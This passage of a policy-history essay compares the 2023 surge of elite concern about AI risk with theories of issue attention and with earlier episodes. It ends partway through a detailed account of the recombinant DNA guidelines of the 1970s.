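# Earlier surges of elite concern about technology risk, and what they show about AI policy after 2023

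## The 2023 surge in AI attention and the comparison with earlier episodes

In 2023 heads of government rather suddenly took up the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The American company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next thirteen months, well-known researchers warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction, the US Senate held nine closed forums on the technology, President Joe Biden signed a long executive order about it, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration that mentions "catastrophic" harm. Much of this attention had faded within about two years.

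Other risks had drawn similar surges of concern. In the 1970s, molecular biologists raised the alarm about their own gene-splicing experiments. Concern about nanotechnology rose in the 2000s. In 2009, an alliance of environmental groups and large companies helped get a climate bill through the US House of Representatives, but the bill had failed by the end of 2010. The main reason for comparing these three episodes with AI is that their outcomes are known, while the outcome for AI is not yet known.

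### The events of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023, came first. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop quickly. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The letter's web page shows 31,810 signatures, including Elon Musk's, but no major lab announced a pause.

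On 30 May another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a much shorter statement. Its single sentence, quoted in full in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), puts the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war and calls reducing it "a global priority". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, signed it. So did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable models. Signing committed them to no specific action, which probably made the statement easier to sign than the March letter. Some observers were suspicious of warnings from people selling the product, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the statement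 was marketing.

Congress took up AI in September. On the 13th, Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, brought almost two dozen executives, advocates and sceptics to a private meeting and asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. He told reporters that everyone had raised a hand (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*). They agreed on little else. IBM's chief executive, for instance, opposed the licences that other companies favoured. By 6 December the senators had held nine sessions with 165 guests (Lazzaro, 2023, *2023's most pleasant surprise*). One session dealt with "doomsday scenarios" and most of the others with subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, so the surge in attention was about more than extinction. The sessions led to a 31-page roadmap (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate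 AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*).

Without waiting for Congress, Biden issued an executive order on 30 October 2023 that directed over 50 federal bodies to carry out more than 100 actions, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a Congressional Research Service briefing (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Many of these actions concerned visas, civil rights or the government's own use of AI. The most important provision for the largest models required their developers to tell the government about training and testing, under an existing law, the Defense Production Act. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Researchers estimated at the time that no existing model had used that much and that GPT-4 was just under the threshold, so the rule was aimed almost entirely at future systems. An executive order needs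 no vote in Congress, but a later president can cancel it just as easily, as Donald Trump did on 20 January 2025 (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, notes).

Two days after Biden signed, the British government opened a summit at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) concerns "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. Both the United States and China agreed to it. It imposes no binding duties and leaves each country free to make its own policy. On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing models. *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants, but not China. British ministers told Parliament that they had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced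 models, and that Bengio would lead an international report on the science.

At the end of 2023, *Redefining AI governance*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, said that "AI safety" had gone from a technical specialism to a term legislators used, but that real policy progress was still distant.

### Who carried the surge

An elite-driven surge is a rise in political attention that scientists, executives, officials, foundations and professional advocates start and sustain, while voters and mass organisations play little or no part. Schumer's first forum illustrates why people describe 2023 this way. He invited one academic, Deborah Raji of Berkeley, alongside Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. Jalonick and O'Brien report that Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit, estimated the combined wealth in the room at $550 billion. The Republican senator Josh Hawley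 stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

Some of this was deliberate. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher who broadly shares the advocates' worries, argues that the safety movement decided early on to be "an elite movement" with little to offer the general public. His main example in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, an essay written after the 2025 Paris AI summit, is Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the Bletchley summit. Prominent advocates met Sunak repeatedly at a time when politicians knew little about AI and were happy to admit it, and the summit and the British institute followed.

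There is little systematic evidence on who led the debate. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched Swedish newspapers' opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that dealt substantively with AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. Only 11 articles made long-term or existential risk their core argument. Academics wrote eight of those, and people from industry wrote or co-wrote the other three. This supports the idea that politicians were following. But the study covers one small country, and because elites write on opinion pages, it can show which elite led the debate but not whether the public was ahead of all of them.

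There are also reasons to doubt the label "elite". The public could try ChatGPT, and anybody could sign the March letter. Civil rights and labour groups took part in the first Senate forum, and the guest list broadened later in the series. The Center for AI Safety presented its statement as reflecting growing public feeling, and cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future.

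### Agreement and salience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a similar result from July 2023, when YouGov put the wording of the extinction statement to 1,001 US voters and 70% agreed with it. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, commissioned the poll. A pause on AI research was less popular but still had more supporters than opponents. In one survey that first showed respondents arguments on both sides, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it, according to a review of US polls that September by the research group AI Impacts.

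Five days after the Bletchley summit closed, however, Axios' *Poll* (2023) reported that Americans considered regulating AI a less important task for government than avoiding government shutdowns, health care, gun reform, immigration and the war between Israel and Hamas. The Benton Institute's *AI Regulation is Not a Priority for Americans* gives a fuller account of the same survey, which Axios conducted with the pollster Morning Consult. It reports that 69% of adults were concerned about the development of AI, yet regulating it came 11th of 15 priorities, with 27% calling it a top one. Even 27% overstates the priority people gave AI, since respondents could call many things a top priority. AI Impacts notes that when Gallup asked in 2023 for the country's single most important problem, under 1% named AI.

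These results are compatible because agreement and salience are different things. Agreement is the side a person takes when a pollster raises an issue. Salience is how much the issue affects people's thinking and votes. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to communicate AI risk, defines it as an issue's rank among the problems that the public considers important. A person can sincerely agree that extinction should be a global priority and then vote on rent and hospital waiting times, so a legislator can ignore that person's view on AI without losing their vote. The companies that would have to obey a new rule do notice it, and they have lobbyists. This is presumably why Leicht grants that safety measures poll well but calls them "no vote winner yet".

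One experimental study suggests that politicians could not easily have made AI more salient by campaigning on it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, published in 2026, tested competing political messages about AI and automation in several countries. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less willing to take political action. The messages were about the economy, so the finding may not apply to messages about extinction or catastrophe. AI's low ranking also did not last. By 2026, the polling in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* had AI ahead of guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue.

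### Leicht's verdict of December 2024

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a law can pass. Leicht (2024) reviewed two years of advocacy in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* and concluded that the window of 2022–2024 had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". California's SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models, had failed and left behind a "galvanized opposition". Biden's order was in danger. The EU had passed its AI Act but used up a lot of goodwill in doing so. Only Britain's new government seemed to be keeping most of its predecessor's commitments. Leicht doubted that the campaign had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 much more likely.

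Much of his explanation is about timing. Advocates wanted rules for systems that did not exist yet, and to justify strict rules they had to describe frightening scenarios. They usually hedged carefully, but the hedges were lost in short meetings and press coverage. Some officials came away more worried about AI-assisted pathogens than the evidence then justified, and when studies found limited current risk, the people who had stressed the danger lost credibility. Such rules also impose paperwork and reporting duties immediately, while few voters will give anyone credit for preventing a disaster years later.

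Leicht also blames the safety advocates' alliances. In Europe, the advocates wanted rules for general-purpose models and ended up defending an entire bill, including parts that industry and the right disliked. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill as a way to slow AI down for the union's benefit. Many opponents kept fighting after the bill's sponsors had made real concessions, and Leicht expected them to be quicker next time because they now knew each other.

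He makes an exception for the AI safety institutes. Companies organise against rules much more readily than against a new public office, so the institutes were politically easy to set up, and they gathered expertise that governments could draw on when the next window opened. He would have used more of the first window to fund them and give them a basis in law.

This is one strategist's judgement, made the month after Trump's election, and he cannot show what would have happened if the advocates had waited. He concedes that his case is weaker if dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, with no smaller accidents to warn people first. He also accepts that anyone who thought this was the only chance should, if anything, have pushed harder. His praise for the institutes was also early, since the oldest had existed for only thirteen months.

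### Three earlier episodes

In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading molecular biologists publicly asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. They feared that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California proposed replacing this voluntary pause with laboratory safety rules graded by risk. Some members of Congress later wanted legislation.

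Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre, raised two different fears. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned of tiny machines that could copy themselves out of control. Toxicologists were more worried about the effect of very small particles on the body, as were Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering in 2004. Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, the campaigners at the ETC Group asked for a moratorium, and the British academies proposed safety testing and changes to ordinary chemicals regulation.

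Under a cap-and-trade system, the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to pollute within that limit. In 2007, after climate scientists had warned of global warming for decades, several environmental organisations and large companies formed a partnership to press for such a law in the United States. The House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on one. The case is a slightly awkward fit for this comparison because the danger came from burning coal, oil and gas, not from a new invention. It is still relevant because executives, foundations and professional advocates did much of the campaigning, and organised opponents defeated them.

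The comparison is meant to establish what lasted from each episode after attention faded, and how the episode differs from AI. Attention fades, in this sense, when legislators, the press and governments give a problem lastingly less of it, whether or not anyone has solved the problem. The economist Anthony Downs described such a decline in 1972 as part of a regular cycle. A legacy is a rule, institution, programme, trained group or political alignment that a surge created and that still operates after attention has fallen. By that definition, both the British institute and the opposition to SB 1047 could be legacies of 2023.

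The descriptions "elite-driven" and "faded" need to be tested separately against each of the four cases. Congress had its own reasons for taking up gene splicing, and the climate campaigners of 2009 had the support of mass-membership organisations. Both descriptions are open to dispute for AI, because a large majority already said in 2023 that they were worried and because the attention came back.

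## How political attention rises, fades and returns

Since at least the early 1970s, scholars have tried to explain why a problem suddenly starts to matter to the public and to governments, and why it often stops mattering before anyone has solved it. The best-known explanation is still the "issue-attention cycle", which Downs (1972) described in *Up and down with ecology*. He argued that most "crises" in American domestic life have less to do with changes in real conditions than with a regular cycle in which the public becomes very interested in a problem and then gets bored with it. His main example was the environment, which had changed much more slowly than public attitudes toward it.

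### Downs's five stages

The cycle begins with what Downs calls the pre-problem stage. The harm already exists, and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed about it, but most people pay no attention. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse at this stage than when the public later took an interest, and he gave racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples.

The next stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". The public suddenly notices the problem, often because of dramatic events such as the riots in American cities between 1965 and 1967. People are frightened but confident that society can fix the problem fairly quickly and without changing much. Downs attributes this confidence partly to American voters, who press their leaders to claim that every problem has a solution.

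In the third stage, people gradually realise that a solution would take money and require large groups to give up something they value. Cars cause congestion and smog, for example, but millions of people keep buying them because they want to get around. Downs accepted that a technical fix can sometimes remove a harm without such a sacrifice, but he thought this was unusual for the most pressing social problems, in which one group typically benefits from another's disadvantage.

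Interest then declines in a fourth stage, which is hard to separate from the third. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and try not to think about it, and others get bored. By this time, another issue has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery and is competing for attention.

The last stage, the post-problem stage, is a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. It differs from the first stage because the government may have set up new institutions, programmes and policies while interest was high. Downs wrote that these "almost always persist" and often have some effect. He pointed to the Office of Economic Opportunity, created in the 1960s War on Poverty, which still existed in 1972 although poverty had faded as a public issue. Later events weakened this example. Another agency replaced the office in 1975 and Congress abolished that agency in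 1981, though other departments kept some of the office's programmes going, including Head Start for young children. Downs also expected a once-prominent problem to recapture public interest from time to time, or to become attached to a newer problem. He thought such a problem gets, on average, more attention and effort than one the public has never discovered.

Downs did not claim that every social problem goes through the cycle. The ones that do generally have three characteristics:

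- Most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does, usually under 15% of the population, so nothing in their own lives keeps reminding them of it.
- The arrangements that cause the suffering also benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Car owners and highway lobbies, for instance, gained from a ban on spending fuel taxes on public transport.
- The problem is not exciting in itself, or has stopped being exciting. Public interest in the causes of the riots fell sharply once the riots, or at least the nightly television pictures of them, stopped.

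Fear of a new technology fits this model only partly. Downs was writing about harms that people were already suffering and that had often been worse in the past, whereas the worst harm from a feared technology would come in the future, if at all. The burdens of a precaution therefore come before the harm it is meant to prevent, as Leicht pointed out about rules for AI. Downs's second condition fits well, since somebody nearly always expects to profit from the technology. But the model describes the general public. A surge of elite concern can lead to hearings and summits without most voters ever reaching the stage of alarmed discovery, and in that case it must end for some reason other than their boredom.

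### Peters and Hogwood's test

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood tried to measure it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They also noticed that Downs had not made clear whether people realise the cost of a solution before or after the government has acted. If they realise it beforehand, the government may never pass a law or set up an agency. Otherwise, organisations with staff and budgets already exist, and these do not close automatically when the public loses interest.

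Peters and Hogwood measured political attention by changes in the organisation of the US federal government. They used the official *United States Government Manual* to record changes between 4 March 1933 and 1 July 1982. They counted an "initiation" when the government set up a new body, a "succession" when it replaced a body with one or more others that had similar tasks or clients, and a "termination" when it closed a body without replacing it. They found 2,071 such events, sorted them into 15 policy areas and a category for the rest, and grouped them by decade. These changes are a better sign of political interest than budgets are, because creating or closing an organisation usually takes a law or some other explicit decision, while a budget can grow simply because more people become entitled to a benefit.

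Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, and health, energy and justice in the 1970s. Some peaks were much stronger than others. In defence, 61% of all changes came in the 1940s, while in natural resources 29% came in the 1970s and 26% in the 1930s.

Downs had predicted more activity after the peak than before it, and Peters and Hogwood found that organisational activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before. This average covers only five areas, because the data include no earlier period for areas that peaked in the 1930s and no later period for those that peaked in the 1970s. Education is one of the five, although by their own count it peaked in the 1970s. The increase is clear in welfare, which had between 7 and 11 changes in each decade before its peak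 and 25 afterwards. Transport had 19 or 20 changes in each earlier decade and 22 afterwards, but that final period lasted twelve and a half years, so it is hard to see any increase.

After a burst of initiations, governments mostly replaced and rearranged what they had just created. In commerce, these successions made up 38% of all events in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood give four reasons for this. Sometimes the need for a body disappears, as it did for some defence organisations after the Second World War ("problem exhaustion"). Governments that do a great deal in a short time make mistakes that they later have to correct. Developing even a successful policy may require replacing the body that runs it. Political priorities also change. A programme's name can therefore disappear while its work continues elsewhere, so anyone who looks only for surviving names will undercount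 what a surge has left behind.

They then compared their counts with 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Twelve of the policy areas came up in the answers. In seven, the government's organisational activity and public concern peaked in the same decade, and in four the activity peaked a decade later. Social welfare was the only area where the government's activity peaked first. This is some evidence that governments respond to the public, but a comparison by decade cannot show which moved first in the seven areas where both peaked in the same decade.

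All of this measures how governments organise their departments, which is related to attention but not the same thing. A department can reorganise without changing its policy, or change its policy without reorganising, as the Army Corps of Engineers did when it altered its approach to the environment.

Peters and Hogwood could not properly test Downs's own example, the environment. They found no organisational changes in environmental policy before the 1960s, 11 in that decade and 22 between 1970 and mid-1982, so their data end before any decline could show. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* describes two national surveys that asked people to choose between paying higher prices and taxes to protect the environment and paying less but having more pollution. In 1975, 60% chose to pay more, and in 1977, 68% did, so by this measure Americans still accepted the cost five years after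 Downs wrote. As with the 2023 polls on AI, however, agreement in a survey does not show that an issue is salient. Resources' later article *Public opinion on the environment* reports that Americans wanted toxic waste sites cleaned up, but most knew nothing about the arguments over renewing Superfund, the federal clean-up programme, and left such details to their representatives. When the public agrees on a goal but is not following the issue, the people who stay involved presumably decide the details.

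### Policy windows and bursts of change

If political attention is usually short, it matters a great deal which proposals are ready while it lasts. John Kingdon examined this in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years and often before anyone in power has asked for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the national mood. A policy window opens when the three streams come together.

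A policy window can open when a new problem appears, when people redefine an old one, or when the government or the public mood changes. According to Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*, which draws on a summary of Kingdon, the window closes when the problem seems to have been fixed, when people decide the effort is going nowhere, when a crisis passes or a key person leaves, or when no single proposal emerges. *Policy Windows* compares it to the launch window for a space flight. A crew that misses it has to wait until the planets line up again.

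Advocates who start drafting when the window opens are usually too late, because officials often move on to another problem before considering the options for this one. Drafting early is hard when the danger is new, since nobody may yet know which rules would work. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), one consequence of poor agenda management is that windows close before workable solutions have enough evidence behind them. The paper also separates getting problems and proposals onto the agenda, which is the main subject of Kingdon's theory, from getting proposals adopted. A bill can address a recognised problem, be fully drafted and have a sympathetic president, and still fail in the Senate.

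Kingdon's framework is also easy to apply too loosely, because it can be made to fit any outcome after the fact. Analysts can always say that a window was open if a law passed, or that it was too small or had already shut if the law failed. The framework is more useful before the outcome is known, as a list of things to look for: a written proposal, a legislator willing to sponsor it, and a date after which the politics will probably be worse.

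In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied several decades of American policy and found long periods of very little change followed by short bursts of major change. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. In the quiet periods, a small group of officials, specialists and companies runs an issue, and outsiders don't interfere because the issue has a good reputation. Civilian nuclear power in the United States is the standard example. Its promoters controlled the policy for years, but lost that control permanently after critics damaged the industry's public image and took their case to regulators, courts and other congressional committees.

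Researchers in this tradition usually attribute the bursts to limited attention. Officials cannot follow every warning, so they ignore a slow build-up of bad news and then overreact when they finally notice it. For a long time this explanation was more assumed than tested. If it is right, the size of a political surge and the quiet that follows are both weak evidence of how large the danger is.

Downs describes spikes in attention that look similar to those in Baumgartner and Jones, but he expects different outcomes. For Downs, a spike mostly ends in disappointment, with a few institutions left over. For Baumgartner and Jones, control of an issue can also change hands for decades during a spike. This is hard to see at the time, because two years of falling press coverage would look much the same in both cases.

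### Why gun control stayed on the agenda

Some issues do not fade, and *Why Do Issues "Whose Time Has Come" Stick Around?* (Goss and Lacombe, 2023) argues that gun control in the United States has become one of them. It used to be close to a textbook case of the cycle, in which a terrible shooting led to demands for stricter laws, the gun lobby organised against them, and supporters lost interest before legislators acted.

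Goss and Lacombe collected 5,179 letters to the editor about guns and gun laws, published between 1930 and 2019 in the Arizona Republic, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the Chicago Tribune and the New York Times. They regard letters as a better sign of engagement than poll answers because writing one takes some effort. The number of letters jumped after notorious shootings, as Downs would have predicted. To measure attention in quiet periods, they averaged the three years with the fewest letters in each decade. This average was 4 letters a year in the 1960s, 19 in the 1970s and 1980s, 60 in the 1990s, 46 in the 2000s and 104 in the 2010s. Attention still rose and fell, but its low points were much higher in the 2010s than in the 1960s.

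People who wanted stricter laws accounted for the recent growth. Until the mid-2000s, letters from opponents of regulation outnumbered theirs by two or three to one, and around 2010 the balance reversed. In surveys of people who had contacted an elected official about guns, about 58% were on the pro-gun side in 1996, and about 60% were on the gun-control side in 2018.

Goss and Lacombe explain this by recurring threats combined with partisan polarisation. Mass shootings became more frequent and more deadly, while many states loosened their gun laws, including twenty-three that stopped requiring a permit to carry a concealed weapon. More letter writers blamed such laws for harm, so some of the gun lobby's victories in the states helped to keep its opponents engaged. Some writers said they were afraid to go to a synagogue or send a child to school. Guns had also become an issue that divided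 the two parties, which gave Democrats with no special interest in guns a partisan reason to be angry after each shooting. The letters became more hostile to the Republican Party, while hostility to gun-rights supporters, which had always been high, stayed about the same.

The letters started to increase before most of the growth in campaign groups' budgets, so the dates do not support the idea that well-funded groups were behind the increase. In 2010 the five main national groups had a combined budget of about $12 million a year, and their budgets had been flat for at least five years. Most of the growth came after the shooting at Sandy Hook primary school in December 2012, and by 2019 the movement's combined budgets had reached $162 million. Goss and Lacombe accept that the new organisations then helped to sustain, and probably speed up, a trend they had not started.

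This evidence covers one issue in one country, as the researchers say, and the argument depends on events that happened at about the same time. Editors also choose which letters to print, although the trend was broadly similar at all four newspapers and in Google searches. Durable attention did not bring quick legislation. In 2022, Congress passed its first significant gun law in nearly thirty years, more than a decade after the balance of letters had changed, and polarisation may well have contributed to the delay.

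Goss and Lacombe think gun control stayed on the agenda because of a partisan divide and a series of real events that made ordinary people think "that could have been my child". This is rather discouraging for elite-driven surges, because scientists can describe a catastrophe that might happen but cannot supply such events. If the issue also has no partisan divide, it has neither of the things Goss and Lacombe credit.

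### Four questions for each episode

These theories disagree in places, but together they suggest four questions to ask about recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, cap-and-trade and AI.

Downs focused on the public, as did Goss and Lacombe, while most other research on agendas is about officials. To check whether the public or officials were involved in a surge, researchers can look at who testified, who paid for the campaign, who wrote to legislators, and whether anyone outside the professions concerned took part. A surge that depends on a few dozen prominent people can end because they change their minds or return to their usual work.

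Following Kingdon, a proposal was ready to be enacted if it was specific and someone in authority could have adopted it that month. It could be a bill, but it could also be a funding agency's conditions for research grants, which need no vote in the legislature.

Downs argues that attention fades because people learn what solving the problem would require and get bored. Other possible explanations are Peters and Hogwood's "problem exhaustion" and a defeat in the legislature.

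Peters and Hogwood's results show that a search for what remains after attention fades has to include successors under new names. It also has to extend outside government. Peters and Hogwood counted only federal organisations, so their data would not include a trained group of specialists or a new lobby against regulation. How long laws last after they pass is a separate question, and there is better evidence on it than Downs's "almost always".

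### Three ways for attention to end

What one should learn from an episode depends partly on why the attention ended. Attention to a feared technology can end because experts lower their estimate of the risk, because the technology does not arrive, or because opponents defeat the proposal to control it. These categories are an analytical device and not an established theory. They are not supported by a body of data like Peters and Hogwood's 2,071 events, and they are useful only if evidence can distinguish them.

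| What ends the attention | Experts' estimate of the danger | The technology | The proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk falls | Lower, because of new evidence | Exists and is in use | Its own supporters drop or relax it |
| Feared technology does not arrive | Much the same, if anyone were to build it | Does not exist in the feared form | Has nothing to apply to yet |
| Opponents defeat the proposal | The same or higher | Exists and is in use | Its supporters still want it but lack the votes |

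The best evidence that attention declined because people's estimates of the risk fell would be experiments, or a long record of safe use, that came before the decline and changed the minds of those who had raised the alarm. If only the technology's promoters changed their estimates, or if the rules became looser while the evidence stayed the same, commercial pressure would be a better explanation.

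When concern fades because a technology has failed to arrive, experts may still think the technology would be disastrous, but expect it later or no longer believe that anyone can build it. Evidence of this would include missed forecasts, abandoned research programmes and a shift of concern to a more ordinary, existing product. This kind of ending is also the easiest to reverse, because the old argument becomes relevant again if someone builds the technology.

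Political defeats leave the clearest records, including votes, lobbying expenses, and legislators' shifts from supporting a measure one year to avoiding it the next. It is important to check whether expert concern stayed high while the proposal was failing, because if it did, the defeat is not evidence either way about whether the danger was real.

An episode can combine these endings. For example, a bill can fail because estimates of the risk have fallen, since its opponents will quote any reassuring study. The order of events helps to separate the two endings, because a study published after the bill failed cannot have caused the failure. Attention can also end in ways that are not in the table. A war or a recession can push an issue aside, or a government can take a superficial step that satisfies people who were not following closely. The three earlier episodes appear to provide one example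 of each ending. Anybody who picks three cases after the fact can make them fit three categories, so the dates and records have to support the label in each case.

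## Recombinant DNA: guidelines without a law

Between 1973 and 1981, American molecular biologists raised an alarm about recombinant DNA and obtained federal safety rules, most of which the government then relaxed. Congress considered more than a dozen bills and passed none. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, issued the rules and made them a condition of its grants. A much-amended version is still in force. The alarm over recombinant DNA is the obvious candidate for a surge that ended because estimated risk fell. Most of the evidence supports that explanation, although the dates fit it less well than one might expect.

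### The technique and the feared accident

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts DNA from two organisms with enzymes and joins the pieces. Typically one piece is a gene of interest and the other is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The researcher puts the combined ring into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides. Laboratories could get large amounts of a single gene this way, and they hoped to use bacteria to make proteins such as insulin. Researchers published the first successes in 1972 and 1973.

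Much of the worry came from the choice of bacterium, *Escherichia coli*. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) pointed out that the species lives in the human gut and contributes to some human diseases. A laboratory worker might unknowingly swallow a few bacteria that had been given a gene for a toxin, or DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. If the bacteria survived in the gut, or passed the plasmid to those already living there, the worker could carry the new DNA home and spread it to other people, and any cancer might take years to appear. In 1973 nobody could say how probable any of these steps was.

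### From a conference letter to federal guidelines

In June 1973, participants at the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, heard about the new technique and voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, who chaired the meeting, wrote the letter to the Academy. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* quotes their warning that the new molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public". They asked for a committee to study the problem and recommend "specific actions or guidelines".

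The Academy appointed a panel under Paul Berg, which reported in July 1974. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), a briefing for Congress, summarises the panel's three recommendations: scientists should postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risk, NIH should set up a committee to write guidelines, and experts from different countries should meet to discuss the danger. The panel had no authority to enforce a pause, but it asked scientists to postpone experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses.

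About 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. They voted to replace the pause with precautions that would be stricter for experiments that seemed riskier. NIH could adopt such a proposal without a vote in Congress, and it already had the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) to work out the details. The committee first met right after Asilomar and agreed on draft guidelines that December.

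NIH could have issued the draft at once, but its director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on a public hearing. He had held the post for only a few months, and his insistence annoyed many of the scientists. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson explains that he saw openness as the only way to lower the tension and prepare to defend whatever NIH decided. The hearing took place in February 1976, and NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June.

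The guidelines are an example of soft rules, which bind without a regulatory statute and also include funding conditions, standards and voluntary commitments. A university that broke the guidelines risked its grants. That autumn the other federal research agencies agreed to impose the same conditions. A company that took no federal money could ignore them, but this gap was fairly small in the 1970s. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the RAC, notes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that federal agencies paid for most recombinant DNA research at the time.

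### Containment, and how the rules for one experiment changed

The guidelines banned a few experiments, including work with the DNA of certain pathogens and any deliberate release of altered organisms. They gave every other type of experiment two ratings, one for "physical containment" and one for "biological containment" (Talbot, 1983, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*).

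Physical containment, which covered the building and equipment, had four levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with standard precautions. P3 laboratories had limited access and safety cabinets with curtains of flowing air. P4 was a sealed facility with airlocks, showers and cabinets that workers could reach into only through attached gloves. Time's *Doomsday* (1977) gives putting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli* as an example of P1 work, and experiments with animal tumour viruses or primate cells as examples of P4 work. In the spring of 1977, two new P4 facilities were almost ready, one of them a white trailer behind barbed wire on NIH's grounds.

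Biological containment means using a microbe that would die if it escaped. The guidelines recognised three grades of *E. coli* K-12, a strain that laboratories had grown for decades. EK1 was the standard strain. An EK2 strain had to be weak enough that no more than about one cell in 100 million would preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals. Researchers could sometimes compensate for a less secure laboratory by using a weaker microbe, or the other way round.

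The 1976 rules treated primate DNA as especially risky because it might contain viruses that could also infect people. To copy random fragments of monkey DNA in K-12, a researcher needed either a P4 laboratory and an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory and an EK3 strain. This came close to a ban, because hardly anyone had a P4 laboratory and NIH had not yet approved an EK3 strain. The revision of December 1978 lowered the requirements, so the experiment no longer needed P4. In January 1980, NIH lowered physical containment again for many K-12 experiments, in most cases to P1. Many researchers now had to notify only a committee at their own institution and no longer had to send NIH the details. Johnson estimates that about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so this affected most of the field. NIH relaxed the rules further in November 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 work altogether,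 so the monkey DNA experiment no longer needed permission.

For the first half of that period the rules had barely changed, although Fredrickson thought they needed revision within six months. NIH had promised to revise them often but had set no procedure for doing so. It had also kept most decisions in Washington, partly because scientists did not want colleagues at their own universities second-guessing their experiments, but the scientists then resented the delays. The 1978 version fixed this by requiring NIH to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before the RAC met. The committee discussed the change in public, and the director decided. The revision also put more non-scientists on the RAC. NIH then used the more open process that critics had demanded to relax the rules quickly.

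### Cambridge and Congress take up the issue

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy in private. He proposed a bill to create a national commission to study advances in biomedical science. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) reports that the bill passed the Senate in May 1976 and died in the House.

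The sharpest challenge came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976, two biologists, Harvard's Nobel laureate George Wald and his wife, Ruth Hubbard, opposed Harvard's plans for recombinant DNA work. Alfred Vellucci, the city's mayor and an old adversary of the university, took up their cause. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he told Time. At the council's request, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to a three-month moratorium on P3 research, which the council later extended by four months.

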